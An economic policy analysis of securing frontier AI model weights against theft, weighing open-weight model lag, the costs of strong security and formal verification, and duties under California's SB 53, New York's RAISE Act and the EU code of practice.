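Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model had reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

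Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in October for hacking, the ability most relevant to H. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth.

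Suppose a stolen model does $300 million of external harm each month until an open model catches up. With a three-month lag, H is $900 million, as in the table. With a seven-month lag, H is $2.1 billion, and the best spending without a legal deterrent rises from $23 million to $27 million. On this curve, even a large error in estimating the lag changes the best spending by only a few million dollars.

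These lags run from the day a closed model became available to the public. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who stole a model before its release would have longer to use it before an open model caught up, and would have it before the developer finished testing it. A thief could also use the model to speed up its own AI research, and some of that advantage might last after the weights were out of date.

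DuPont's roof would also have been useful for only a few months, and Goldberg treated this as a reason not to require it. That reasoning does not apply well to weights. The roof would have had no use once the plant was finished, but an AI developer soon has a newer model to protect and can keep it in the same isolated data centre. The lag does justify guarding old models less. A developer could reasonably move last year's weights to cheaper storage once open models have overtaken them.

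### What strong security costs

The size of H matters largely because security is expensive. RAND warned in 2024 that protecting weights adequately would take large investments, and that developers needed to start on them immediately. Some of the strongest protections, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, take years to prepare. A developer that wants to be secure against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029 therefore has to start paying now, before it knows how dangerous its models will be.

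The burden on researchers may be greater than the money spent on buildings and equipment. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how strong security could affect a researcher's working day. She might need permission to run an experiment or use a tool. If a monitoring system locked her workspace by mistake, she would have to wait for someone to unlock it. She might not be able to take large amounts of data out of an experiment, in case the data revealed something about the weights, and she could discuss her work with fewer colleagues. The essay also predicts limits on using the newest AI models to help with research, because the developer would not yet trust them. According to the essay, these limits may seem a small burden now but will become a large one once models do the work as well as human researchers.

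The essay doesn't estimate the cost of these delays, but even a small slowdown could cost more than the guards. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on research (another invented figure) and security makes that research 5% less productive, the loss is $250 million a year. With losses that large, the best level of security could be well below what the earlier examples suggest, even if H is large.

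Outsiders would bear some of the burden too. According to the essay, the restrictions would be especially hard on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and could help people monitor it. Security that slows this research makes theft less likely but may leave the developer's own models less safe.

When a single developer's research slows, part of its loss is the customers that competitors take by getting ahead. That part is mostly a transfer, since the competitors gain what the developer loses. Developers also find it hard to prove to one another how secure they are, so each may suspect the others of neglecting security and be reluctant to slow down alone. A rule that slowed all the developers it covered equally would not make any of them fall behind the others, though they could still fall behind developers in other countries.

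Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that protecting AI systems is sometimes worthwhile, and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he disagrees with people who think that developers can't protect their systems from capable states, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it isn't worth it. He accepts that the attackers have large advantages, and cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, a cyberattack by states. His focus on weights seems right if the alternative is to protect everything the developer knows, because researchers have to talk to each other about ideas, but few of them need their own copy of the weights.

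### Could AI make the guards cheaper?

A developer could also reduce the cost by using software that attackers can't break. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a computer checks the proof. This used to take so much expert work that few projects could afford it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

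Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, has proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude found bugs that people had missed for years, and had to repair some of them before it could prove anything. Some of the proofs cover only inputs up to a set size.

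In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its own specification, which describes what the program should do, and its own model of the program. They argue that writing those well has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. The two work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. A program can match its specification and still send the weights to anyone with an administrator's password. Verified software also wouldn't stop an employee whose job includes copying the weights.

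Suppose, though, that verified software made each $1 million spent on guards twice as effective, so that 0.2 in the formula for the chance of theft became 0.4. Without a legal deterrent, the owner would spend $7.5 million instead of $11.5 million, and the chance of theft would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The best spending for society would fall from $23 million to about $13 million, and the gap between that and the owner's spending would shrink by half. Trade-secret law also reduced the owner's spending on that curve, but it did not change the risk of theft, so better guards benefit other people in a way that better deterrence does not.

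AI also helps attackers, as the $1,000 Firefox attacks show. A developer that keeps its old software while attack tools get cheaper may have to spend more to keep its risk the same. Verification is likely to help most where a developer can put the weights behind a small amount of well-specified code, because there is less code to prove correct and there are fewer ways around it.

### Laws and promises about weight security

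If the owner's choice leaves a gap, a government can try to close it directly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that large frontier developers must write, publish and implement a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights". Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, adds that this security requirement covers unauthorised changes to the weights as well as copying, by people inside or outside the company. The phrase "unreleased model weights" most naturally includes the weights of a model that the public can use online but can't download.

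*California SB 53* (2025) does not say how secure the weights must be. The legislature's stated intention was "more transparency", and a developer could comply by describing modest security and then providing it. In the example, it could publish a plan to spend $3.5 million. Customers, journalists and investors might object to a weak plan, but they may not see enough of it to judge. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. Some redaction makes sense, since a full description of the security measures would help someone trying to steal the weights.

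New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act copies California's requirements for the framework, which include cybersecurity practices. A developer that complies in California should therefore have to do little more to protect its weights under New York's law.

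Both laws could face a federal challenge. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how President Trump ordered federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The European Union's rules come closer to setting a level of security. Its AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the code is voluntary. The code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), calls for developers who sign it to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list has to include insiders and non-state outside attackers, and the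 developer must take account of what its models can do.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what such a commitment might look like in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the European code. It sets RAND's level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, as the minimum, with stronger security as models become riskier. It also calls for encrypting unreleased weights and limiting unmonitored access to them inside the company.

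Some developers made promises of this kind before any law required them. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger security for more capable models, which roughly matches the result of the calculation if H rises with a model's abilities. A company can rewrite its own policy when the promise becomes expensive. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it does require a large developer to follow its current framework.

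### How a duty changes the owner's choice

A fine adds to what the owner stands to lose from a theft. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even if every theft led to one such fine, the owner in the example would spend only about $50,000 more on guards. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million. If every theft led to a fine of that size and d were 0.2, the owner would raise its spending from $3.5 million to about $13 million, close to the $15 million that is best for society. Neither law fines a developer just for being robbed, so the real effects will be smaller.

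A government could instead require a minimum level of security. Suppose the owner must spend at least $15 million on guards. With d at 0.2, the owner would spend $11.5 million more than it would choose to, and its own expected loss from theft would fall by $4.5 million, leaving it $7 million worse off. The expected harm to other people would fall from $45 million to $4.5 million, so society would gain $33.5 million overall. But if H were −70, the same rule would force the owner to spend money wastefully, as DuPont would have done by building a roof.

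A minimum budget would be a poor rule, because a company can spend $15 million badly. It is better to require developers to be able to stop particular attackers, as METR's framework does, but then somebody has to test whether they can. A uniform requirement also ignores differences between developers, and a developer whose models are a year behind the open ones has almost nothing to protect.

The minimum also changes the benefit of trade-secret law. When the owner was free to choose its spending, the law saved it $8 million on guards and left the chance of theft at 5%. Under a $15 million minimum, the owner spends $15 million whether d is 1 or 0.2, so the law saves nothing on guards. Its whole benefit is fewer thefts, since the chance of theft falls from 2.5% when d is 1 to 0.5% when d is 0.2. With H at $900 million, that reduction is worth $20 million per theft-risk period to society, including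 $18 million to people other than the owner.
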